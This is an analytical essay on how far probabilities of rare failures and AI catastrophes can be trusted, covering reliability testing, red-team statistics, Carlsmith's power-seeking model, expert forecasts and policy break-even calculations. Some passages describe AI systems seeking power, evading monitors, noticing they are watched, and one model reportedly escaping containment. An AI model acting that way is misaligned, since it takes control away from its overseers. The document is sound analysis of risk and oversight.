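Butler and Finelli add that no practical test could confirm independence for very reliable software. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two of them fail together once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. An engineer who took this as proof of independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

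Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program and then sees it run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The program therefore has an even chance of running for as long again as it already has. An observer would need to have seen it run for a billion hours to give it even odds of running for a billion more. Someone who started out confident in the program would need less testing, but nearly all of their final confidence would then come from that initial belief.

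That belief could come from the developer's track record, but a track record is also short. If all ten systems built with a method have succeeded, the same kind of reasoning gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of success. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining several sources of evidence helps, but not nearly enough to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

### What aviation regulators accept instead

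The aviation certification guidance that Littlewood and Strigini examined set no numerical limit on software errors, because no available method could estimate them with enough confidence. Developers were to follow and document good engineering practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini objected that regulators required a very low probability of failure but, because nobody could prove it, accepted an insufficient method of certification.

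Pointing to the safety record is a reasonable reply, and Strigini (2025) himself describes scheduled air travel as remarkably safe. The limit of one failure in a billion hours is also a sensible target, even though no test can confirm it. At that rate, a critical system would have about a 10 percent chance of failing catastrophically somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

But aviation's success is weaker support for relying on good practice in AI. Littlewood and Strigini explain that engineers gain confidence in a new design by changing a trusted one as little as possible, keeping the new one simple, and separating the safety-critical parts from the rest. An AI developer that trains a new model every few months can do little of this inside the model, though the developer can build simple, separate safeguards around it.

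### Why a clean AI test proves less

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use, that somebody notices every failure, and that the system stays the same, but AI tests often violate all four assumptions.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model that gives no harmful answers to 520 test prompts has a harm rate below 0.57 percent, or about 1 in 174, at 95 percent confidence. However, test designers often write many variations of the same prompt. If the prompts come in families of 25 and the answers within a family have a correlation of 0.1, Kaur's correction is

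effective number = 520 / (1 + 24 × 0.1) ≈ 153

This raises the upper bound to roughly 2 percent.

Test prompts may also differ from what people ask in practice. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real queries to chatbots and found that the test prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The queries came from ordinary users, so this doesn't show that the test prompts differ from real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle this.

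Attackers cause a deeper problem because they don't choose inputs at random. If one wording in a million makes the payment agent send money to a stranger, 40,000 ordinary test payments will almost certainly miss it, but a criminal who discovers that wording can use it every time.

Unnoticed failures also weaken the evidence. Jackson and colleagues point out that AI systems can fail in ways that hide the error. If the company's checkers catch only half of the agent's mistakes, a record with no known mistakes gives an upper bound of about 6/n, twice the earlier bound. Model updates also limit how long the evidence is useful. If the company's AI provider replaces the underlying model every three months, ten weeks of testing leave less than three weeks to use the result.

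For agents that can keep trying, what we can conclude from a test with no successes also depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride et al., 2026) considers a dangerous task with four steps. Testers start an agent at each step ten times, and it fails every time. They want to be 97.5 percent confident that its chance of completing the whole task is at most 1 percent. The results support this claim for up to 169 attempts at individual steps if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed in real use than in the test, which the test can't establish.

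Better tests can help more than longer ones. Suppose a skilled team of attackers would break into 90 percent of unsafe systems but only 10 percent of acceptable ones. If the team tries and fails, the odds that the system is unsafe fall ninefold. Kaur calculates that a fixed set of prompts would have to produce about 4,400 clean answers to give equally strong evidence that a model's harm rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. But the team has to show that it can break into 90 percent of unsafe systems, perhaps by practising on models with known weaknesses. If the team tries a hundred prompts and adjusts each one after seeing the last answer, they count as only one trial.

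### How errors grow when estimates are multiplied

Analysts usually obtain very small probabilities by multiplying larger ones, not by counting failures. This lets them estimate events that have never happened, but the errors multiply as well. If an analyst overestimates each of ten steps by 20 percent, the result is too high by a factor of

1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2

Random errors are less harmful. If each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a factor of 1.2, the result will be within a factor of 1.5 of the truth about two-thirds of the time. The sixfold error arises when all the estimates are wrong in the same direction, as they might be if one cautious expert supplied them all.

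Dependence between steps can matter far more. Suppose an attack has two steps, each with a 10 percent chance of success. The attack succeeds 1 percent of the time if the steps are independent, but 10 percent of the time if they always succeed or fail together. With ten such steps, the probability of success is 1 in 10 billion under independence but still 10 percent if they all succeed or fail together. The smaller number is reassuring almost entirely because of the assumption that the steps are independent.

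Testing the steps of an attack separately may not reveal the problem. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give the example of a hidden condition that decides whether every step succeeds. For instance, both steps of an attack might work only at the one company in ten that has left a master password unchanged. Testers who try each step at a different, randomly chosen company will measure a 10 percent success rate for each and multiply them to get 1 percent. But the second step always works where the first does, so the attack's chance of success at a randomly chosen company is 10 percent.

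Analysts can avoid assuming independence by calculating the worst case. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) does this for an imaginary caregiving robot with three layers of protection, which work 95, 90 and 92 percent of the time. If the robot is safe only when all three work, independence implies that it is safe 78.7 percent of the time. Without that assumption, the figure is at least

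0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 = 0.77

The worst case is only slightly lower, so the analyst loses little by using it. The gap is much larger if any one layer is enough to prevent harm. All three layers would then fail together 0.04 percent of the time if their failures were independent, but could do so up to 5 percent of the time, the failure rate of the best layer. Safety claims that rely on several backups therefore need particularly good evidence that the backups don't share a weakness.

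### Averages that depend on losses nobody has seen

Multiplying frequency by average cost gives an unreliable estimate when a few huge losses make up most of the average. Suppose 999 in every 1,000 of the payment agent's mistakes cost $1,000 and the other one costs $10 million. The true average is about $11,000. A company with 100 mistakes on record has a 90 percent chance of having seen only $1,000 mistakes, in which case it would calculate an average of $1,000 and have no sign in its records that larger losses were possible. If one of the 100 was the expensive kind, the calculated average would be about $101,000, roughly nine times the true figure.

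Losses usually come in many sizes, and statisticians call their distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of very large losses falls only slowly as size increases. Suppose the smallest loss is $1,000 and losses above any given size are ten times as common as losses above ten times that size. Losses between $1,000 and $10,000 then contribute about $2,300 to the average loss, as do losses between $10,000 and $100,000 and those in each further tenfold range.

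Among 100 losses, the company would expect only one above $100,000. If no loss could exceed $100,000, the average would be about $4,600. If losses could reach $10 billion, it would be about $16,000, and with no maximum it would be infinite. The company therefore can't estimate the average without knowing the largest possible loss, and it can learn little about that from its past losses. A cap on payments helps because it sets the largest possible loss.

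### The chance that the calculation is wrong

A risk estimate can also be wrong because the reasoning behind it contains a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that for very small probabilities this possibility can matter more than the estimate itself. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

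A safety report estimates only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose that this is one in a billion, that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that the probability of catastrophe if it is flawed is 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then contributes one in a million to the total probability of catastrophe, about a thousand times the reported figure.

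Assuming a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Flaws can arise because the background theory is wrong, the model leaves something out, or somebody makes an arithmetic error. In 1954, American scientists expected a nuclear test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of 4 to 8 megatons of TNT. It released 15, because their model had ignored reactions in one form of lithium.

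The main examples are particle colliders, which some people feared could destroy the Earth. One study put the risk from a type of exotic matter at less than 2 in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 percent. Another team's estimate was less than 1 in 5,000 under one set of assumptions. After a critic found problems in the analysis, the team changed the figure to 1 in 50,000, as *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts.

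The safety argument for one collider had a flaw that went unnoticed for five years while the collider was running. The argument relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth, but if they had, nobody would be alive to observe it. Two researchers corrected for this and still put the risk at less than one in a trillion per year. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) points out that a mistake in a safety assessment does not mean the collider is dangerous.

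The main difficulty in using the formula is that nobody knows how to estimate the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, and the result depends heavily on that estimate. If that chance were one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the reported one in a billion would only double. Ord and colleagues have shown that readers shouldn't take the reported figure at face value, but their formula doesn't supply a reliable replacement.

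A flaw could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower, but an estimate of one in a billion can be too low by far more than it can be too high. Ord and colleagues also apply the argument to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong, the probability in their example is about one in 10 million, still a hundred times the reported figure.

A second argument for safety can reduce the problem. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. The chance of a flaw hardly matters when the estimated probability is larger. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw would barely change the payment company's 1 percent estimate for the theft, even if a flaw meant that the true chance was 10 percent.

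### Decisions that weak evidence can still support

People who quantify risk can answer these objections well if they don't claim too much. Murray and colleagues report ranges and argue that a numerical forecast is easier to prove wrong than a vague one. Almost any result could fit a prediction of a "significant" rise in damage from cyberattacks, but if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise and losses don't change, its builders have to look for the mistake.

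Ranges usually reflect doubt about the inputs, not about whether the model has the right structure, so Ord and colleagues warn that cautious inputs alone are not enough. A conservative bound can also be too loose to use. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on their frequency, but 30 years without an attack would show only that the yearly chance is below about 10 percent. A regulator can't use that bound to judge which of the experts' median forecasts for a major human-caused epidemic is closer to the truth, 0.3 percent without more capable AI or 1.5 percent with it.

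Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini say that the limit on what anyone can prove depends on the system and the available evidence, and they deny having set a fixed one. For example, faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, although engineers then had to worry about the simulation's accuracy. Littlewood and Strigini never thought that engineers should give up on probabilities, and they consider it a benefit of the method if the calculation shows that there is little reason to trust a system before its release.

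A regulator can therefore use the evidence to reject an exaggerated claim without knowing the true probability. For example, a developer that reports a one in a million chance of a serious failure after 1,000 clean tests has shown only that the chance is below about 3 in 1,000.

Weak evidence is also enough when every plausible estimate leads to the same choice, which may be true of the payment company's limit on transfers to new accounts.

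Regulators can use a conservative bound to decide how much backup a system needs. British nuclear guidelines, cited by Littlewood and Strigini, told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. If a plant needed to be safer than that, its designers had to add separate protection.

New evidence can help a company decide how long to trust a system before checking it again. If an agent has worked for a year without a serious failure, and the company has no other evidence about it, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives it a 92 percent chance of getting through the next month without one, but only a 50 percent chance of getting through the next year. The company could renew the agent's permission monthly, keep the cap on payments, and lengthen the renewal period as the record grows.

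## The dispute over numbers for AI disasters that have never happened

Loss of control is the danger that people will become unable to correct or shut down an AI system. Smaller containment failures have already occurred. In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped its containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). But AI has never permanently taken power from humanity, so researchers have no past cases from which to calculate the probability that it will. Some estimate the probability anyway, while others think governments should ignore such estimates.

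### Carlsmith's six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides the danger into six steps. It covers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or military strategy. These systems would also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

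| Step, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
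| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives 0.051, or about 5 percent. An existential catastrophe here means an event that drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures, so it doesn't require everyone to die.

The probabilities were Carlsmith's own judgements, and he asked readers to hold them "very lightly". When he tried low and high values for the steps, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 percent. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent, depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 percent, without showing which steps had changed. AI has since advanced so much that the first step looks far more likely than 65 percent. Treating that step as certain would raise the original result to about 8 percent, and treating the second as certain too would raise it to about 10 percent.

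Carlsmith anticipated several criticisms. People may be reluctant to call any step nearly certain, so adding steps tends to lower the result. They may also underestimate how much one step, if it happened, would change their view of the next. The catastrophe could also happen by another route, for example if somebody built such a system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. He again got about 5 percent from a version with three steps, but this is a weak check because he already knew his first answer.

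In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates argues that averages mislead when the probabilities being multiplied are uncertain by orders of magnitude. His best estimate of the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI is 1.6 percent, and he thinks the risk is more likely than not to be below 3 percent. Suppose, for example, that the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1, 1 or 14 percent. The average is about 5 percent, but the risk is 1 percent or less in two of the three cases. A government that must act before it learns which case is true should still use the 5 percent. Bates's point matters more for research, because finding out which case is true could change the decision.

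### What forecasters estimate, and what they were asked

In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3 percent among experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) points out that individual estimates varied widely around these medians. A quarter of the experts gave 0.25 percent or less, and another quarter gave 12 percent or more. Even after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, the highest quarter of expert estimates were at least 100 times the lowest quarter of superforecaster estimates.

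Estimates also depend on the wording of the question. In the same tournament, the median expert gave a 12 percent chance of a catastrophe that killed over 10 percent of humanity within five years, four times the figure for extinction.

The institute asked a newer panel a similar question between May 19 and June 10, 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave these probabilities that AI would directly cause a catastrophe of that size:

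| By the end of | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030. Turning the two columns into one forecast requires estimating how likely each scenario is. The same panel seemed to consider the rapid one unlikely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed, and a 25 percent chance that, if they did, it would happen by 2039. Multiplying the two gives a 20 percent chance of reaching, by 2039, a milestone less demanding than the one the rapid scenario sets for 2030.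 But the panel made those forecasts in April and May, and AI has advanced quickly since.

A survey by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland produced much more alarming figures. In late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. Axios summed up the result as a 20 percent chance that AI would acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do enough harm to kill millions of people. However, the experts' definition of a catastrophe included not only more than a million deaths but also a financial loss of over $100 billion or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, so an event could count even if nobody died.

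Even with practical safeguards, the experts put every one of the 24 risks above 5 percent, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. If the risks were independent, this would imply at least a 71 percent chance of one or more catastrophes in five years:

1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 0.71

The institute's panel was far less worried about the near future. Its median expert saw a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2031. Multiplying these gives roughly a 16 percent chance of such an event by 2031. Part of the gap comes from wording, since a slow rise in unemployment could count as a catastrophe in the MIT survey but isn't a single event. The 24 risks also overlap, so 71 percent is too high. Still, the two groups of experts probably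 also disagree about the risk itself.

### The case against using these numbers in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government can legitimately stop companies from releasing AI models that anyone can download only if it gives the people who lose by this a reason they could reasonably accept. In their view, a probability is a good reason only if the forecaster can justify it from past cases, an accepted theory or a record of accurate forecasts. They argue that none of these can justify a probability of human extinction caused by AI.

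Car insurers can estimate risk from records of accidents involving similar drivers. Asteroids have never wiped out humanity, but scientists can count thousands of small impacts and use physics to extrapolate to large ones. The comparisons people suggest for AI, such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution, reveal little about whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. Extrapolating from deaths caused by existing AI would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but only for current technology, as titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*.

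Theory is little more help. Some forecasters estimate when advanced AI will arrive by comparing its computing power with that of the human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind this method far shakier than those used to estimate the risk of asteroid impacts. The method also doesn't address whether people would keep control of advanced AI.

It can be hard to tell from a forecaster's track record whether they greatly overestimate rare dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never gives an estimate below 1 percent. The second could overestimate a one-in-a-million danger ten thousandfold. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first forecaster was better.

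That number is so large partly because their two forecasters answer different questions, which makes the difference in skill harder to detect. If both answered the same questions, a rough calculation suggests that about 100,000 forecasts would be enough to tell them apart, or about 1,000 if every question concerned an event with a probability below 1 percent. A long series of questions about rare events could therefore expose someone who exaggerates their probability. A harder objection to answer is that skill at forecasting floods or bank failures might not carry over to superintelligence.

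Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI could transform the world are more likely to study it, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the danger, because they think anyone who wants to restrict freedom carries the burden of proof. That is a political argument about who must justify a policy, so it can't show whether the estimates are too high or too low.

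### Every decision is still a bet

Carlsmith replies to such scepticism that people who care about the future and try to influence it are betting on it, even if they never state a probability. A government that lets a company train a dangerous system without conditions is betting that the conditions would do more harm than good. Governments already face such choices. On June 12, 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

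This reply shows that governments can't avoid judging the risk, but not that a forecaster's number is a good guide. A government's choice is also very weak evidence of how likely it thinks a disaster is. If a safeguard is worth buying at any risk above 1 percent, a government that buys it could believe the risk is 2 percent or 60 percent.

A better reason for stating numbers is that they show where people disagree, which a word such as "significant" can hide. For example, a critic who thinks engineers will find it fairly easy to make AI safe might lower only Carlsmith's third probability, from 40 to 4 percent, which would cut the total to about 0.5 percent. The two could then argue about that probability.

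Breaking the question into parts may also make it easier to answer. Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, for cases with no statistics from which to calculate a probability. In an online discussion of forecasts about nuclear war, Jhrosenberg argued that dividing the problem into parts moves it closer to measurable risk. This works best when there is a record of past cases for some of the parts. Incidents like the breach of Hugging Face could eventually provide such a record for the early stages of a loss of control, but none exists for the permanent loss of human power.

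Putting explicit numbers on AI risk doesn't necessarily lead people to agree. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in April and May 2023 that recruited 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it, to find out why they disagreed. Narayanan and Kapoor note that many of the disagreements came from basic differences in worldview that went beyond AI. More evidence about AI alone may not settle those disagreements.

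The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Carlsmith concedes that his estimates are unstable, that the steps in his argument are too vaguely worded for a prediction market, and that most of the people he discusses the subject with already share his concern. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of extinction as an academic exercise and think they may help private decision-makers. They also accept forecasts of AI milestones for policy, and don't object in principle to giving unique events a probability. But they object to using today's extinction estimates to justify costly public policy.

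They are less cautious about their own preferred policy. They write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader commented that if the risk is too uncertain to justify restrictions, it is also too uncertain to support this claim. Another reader pointed out that policymakers need to know how much a policy would change the risk, and they can't learn that from an estimate of the total risk.

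### Can tests of AI models supply the probability?

Carlsmith had dates and outcomes but almost no measurements, whereas *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has many. It argues that loss of control requires an AI system to have a motive that conflicts with what people want, the capability to do serious harm, and the ability to evade monitoring.

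The framework divides these factors into 13 aspects. Motive has five, including self-preservation and a tendency to flatter users. Capability has three: acting autonomously, hacking, and knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction. The other five concern monitoring. The researchers measured the aspects with 29 tests, each scored from 0 to 1, averaged the scores for each factor, and multiplied the averages:

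loss-of-control score = motive × capability × evasion

A model with scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4 would therefore get 0.096. The 13 AI models they compared scored between 0.06 and 0.17.

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but GPT-5.2 was much less prone to failure in simulations, so capability alone didn't determine the ranking. Models were generally good at recognising that they were being monitored, but they differed widely in whether they acted on it. Turning on step-by-step reasoning raised the motive score by 18 to 33 percent in three models that could run with or without it.

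To test whether the score predicted failures, the researchers gave each model 400 simulated tasks and counted a failure only if the model did something harmful and the monitor missed it. The correlation between a model's score and its average failure rate was 0.84. With only 13 models, a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.95. Across individual scenarios the correlation was 0.57, so the score accounted for about a third of the variation in failures.

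That is good enough to help decide which models to examine first, and it can also guide repairs. For one model, the failure rate fell from 32 to 22 percent after researchers combined training aimed at its worst motives with a monitor given information about the model's weaknesses.

But a score of 0.1 doesn't mean a 10 percent chance of losing control, because the score isn't tied to any event or period of time. Harder tests would lower it without making any model safer. Some of the tests also have little to do with danger. For example, one measure of "curiosity", which counts as a bad motive, is how often a model asks users to clarify an ambiguous request, so a developer could raise its model's score by training it to ask sensible questions more often.

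The failure rates aren't probabilities of a real disaster either, because the researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, and in at least one the instructions told the model to do the forbidden thing. To estimate a yearly risk, analysts would also need to know how often such situations arise in real use and how often people would fail to regain control. The tests give some evidence about Carlsmith's third and fourth steps, but almost none about the fifth, in which a costly failure grows into a permanent loss of human power.

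### When a hundredfold disagreement matters

Decision-makers may not need a precise probability. *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe* argues that they need one only sometimes. One way to find out is to calculate the probability at which a measure would just be worth its cost:

break-even probability = cost / (harm × share of the risk removed)

Suppose a government is considering an AI project that could cause a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. Expert A puts the chance at 0.01 percent and Expert B at 1 percent. They agree about everything else.

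| Measure | Cost | Share of risk removed | Break-even probability | Worth it for A? | Worth it for B? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better monitoring | $50 million | 20% | 0.0025% | Yes | Yes |
| One-year delay | $20 billion | 50% | 0.4% | No | Yes |
| Cancelling the project | $300 billion | 100% | 3% | No | No |

The two experts' estimates of the danger differ by a factor of a hundred, but they disagree about only one of the three measures, the delay. Both would fund monitoring and reject cancellation, because the break-even points for those measures lie outside the range between their estimates. More forecasting would therefore help only with the decision about the delay.

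To decide on the delay, the government could weight the two experts' estimates. Equal weights give an average of about 0.5 percent, just enough to justify the delay, which is worthwhile if Expert B gets more than about 39 percent of the weight. Choosing the weights still takes judgement, but officials may find it easier to decide whether B is nearly as credible as A than to choose a probability themselves.

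They could also compare the worst mistakes. If they delay and A is right, they waste $19.5 billion. If they don't delay and B is right, they give up an expected $30 billion. A government that wants to minimize its largest possible regret would therefore delay. This rule needs no weights, but it gives a lot of influence to whoever has the most extreme estimate.

A wide range of probabilities is enough for a decision when every value in it leads to the same choice. A range from 0.1 to 1 percent would be enough to decide on monitoring and cancellation, but not on delay.

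The answer can change completely if the experts disagree about what a measure would do. Suppose a delay lets less careful rivals take the lead and raises the risk by a tenth. Expert B would then expect the delay to cause $10 billion of harm on top of its $20 billion cost, and the higher B's estimate of the risk, the worse the delay would look. The experts would have to settle whether a delay reduces the risk at all before arguing about how large the risk is.

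Some policies are worthwhile across an even wider range of risk estimates. If better monitoring also prevented $60 million of ordinary faults, it would be worth buying even for someone who thought the chance of catastrophe was zero. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies of this kind, which help on balance even if the risk is negligible. The reader who challenged them on restrictions proposed also checking that a policy would help if the risk was high. Without that check, a government could choose only cheap measures that would be inadequate if Expert B was right.

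The calculation stops being useful if the harm has no upper limit. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, quoted in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, argues that even a 1 percent chance of extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high. That is reasonable for large but finite harms. But if extinction counts as infinitely bad, the break-even probability falls to zero, and both experts would have to support every measure that reduced the risk at all. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God. The same reasoning would also rule out a delay that had any chance of making extinction more likely, so it can't guide a choice between delaying and not delaying.

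### Banning an activity outright

Governments sometimes set rules without weighing costs against probabilities. Jackson and colleagues point out that the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines treat some dangers as intolerable and ban their source. A government could similarly forbid companies to let an AI system copy itself to computers outside their control. An inspector could enforce the ban without estimating the chance that a copied system would take over.

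Deciding what to ban still requires a rough judgement about how dangerous each activity is and what society would lose without it. A ban also has to describe something an inspector can check. A ban on "uncontrollable AI" would only move the dispute to whether a particular system was uncontrollable.

Touzet and colleagues compared five industries, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that all combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with estimates of other risks. They want the same for AI but warn that developers can't yet give strong guarantees about systems whose internal workings they don't understand. They call for research into AI designs that engineers can prove safe. Until such designs exist, a government can more easily forbid a dangerous use of AI than require proof that a permitted use will never go wrong.

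### Losses that have no price

The catastrophe in Carlsmith's argument could happen without killing anyone. People might live comfortably under AI systems that they could never again overrule. The 2026 panel's forecasts of a catastrophe that kills 10 percent of humanity would not cover that outcome.

The same panel did forecast one loss of political freedom. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert saw a roughly 25 percent chance that, if AI progress is rapid, at least two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. The forecasters used the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index to define "authoritarian". The index makes the outcome possible to check, but citizens can lose important rights without their country changing category.

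Budish (2021) argues in *AI's Risky Business* that choosing how to measure risk also determines which harms count and whose expertise matters. Programmers need precise definitions, but people disagree about what fairness and human rights require. He therefore prefers to assess AI risks through public discussion among the people affected, and accepts that the results will be less predictable. However, well-organised groups can dominate such discussions.

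Suppose a government uses AI to detect welfare fraud. The system saves $40 million a year but wrongly accuses 2,000 people, whose payments stop. If officials value each false accusation at $5,000, the harm is $10 million and the system looks worthwhile. If they value each at $30,000, the harm is $60 million and the system no longer looks worthwhile. The result depends on the value officials choose, and there is no market price they can use. Even a high value wouldn't settle whether the government may stop people's payments without hearing them first.

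The government could instead require a hearing before any payment stops, however much money the system saves, and use the cost calculation only to choose among systems that meet this rule. It should still report the number of people wrongly accused, separately from the money. If that number rose from 2,000 to 10,000, citizens would want to know, even if they could never agree on how to value each accusation in money.
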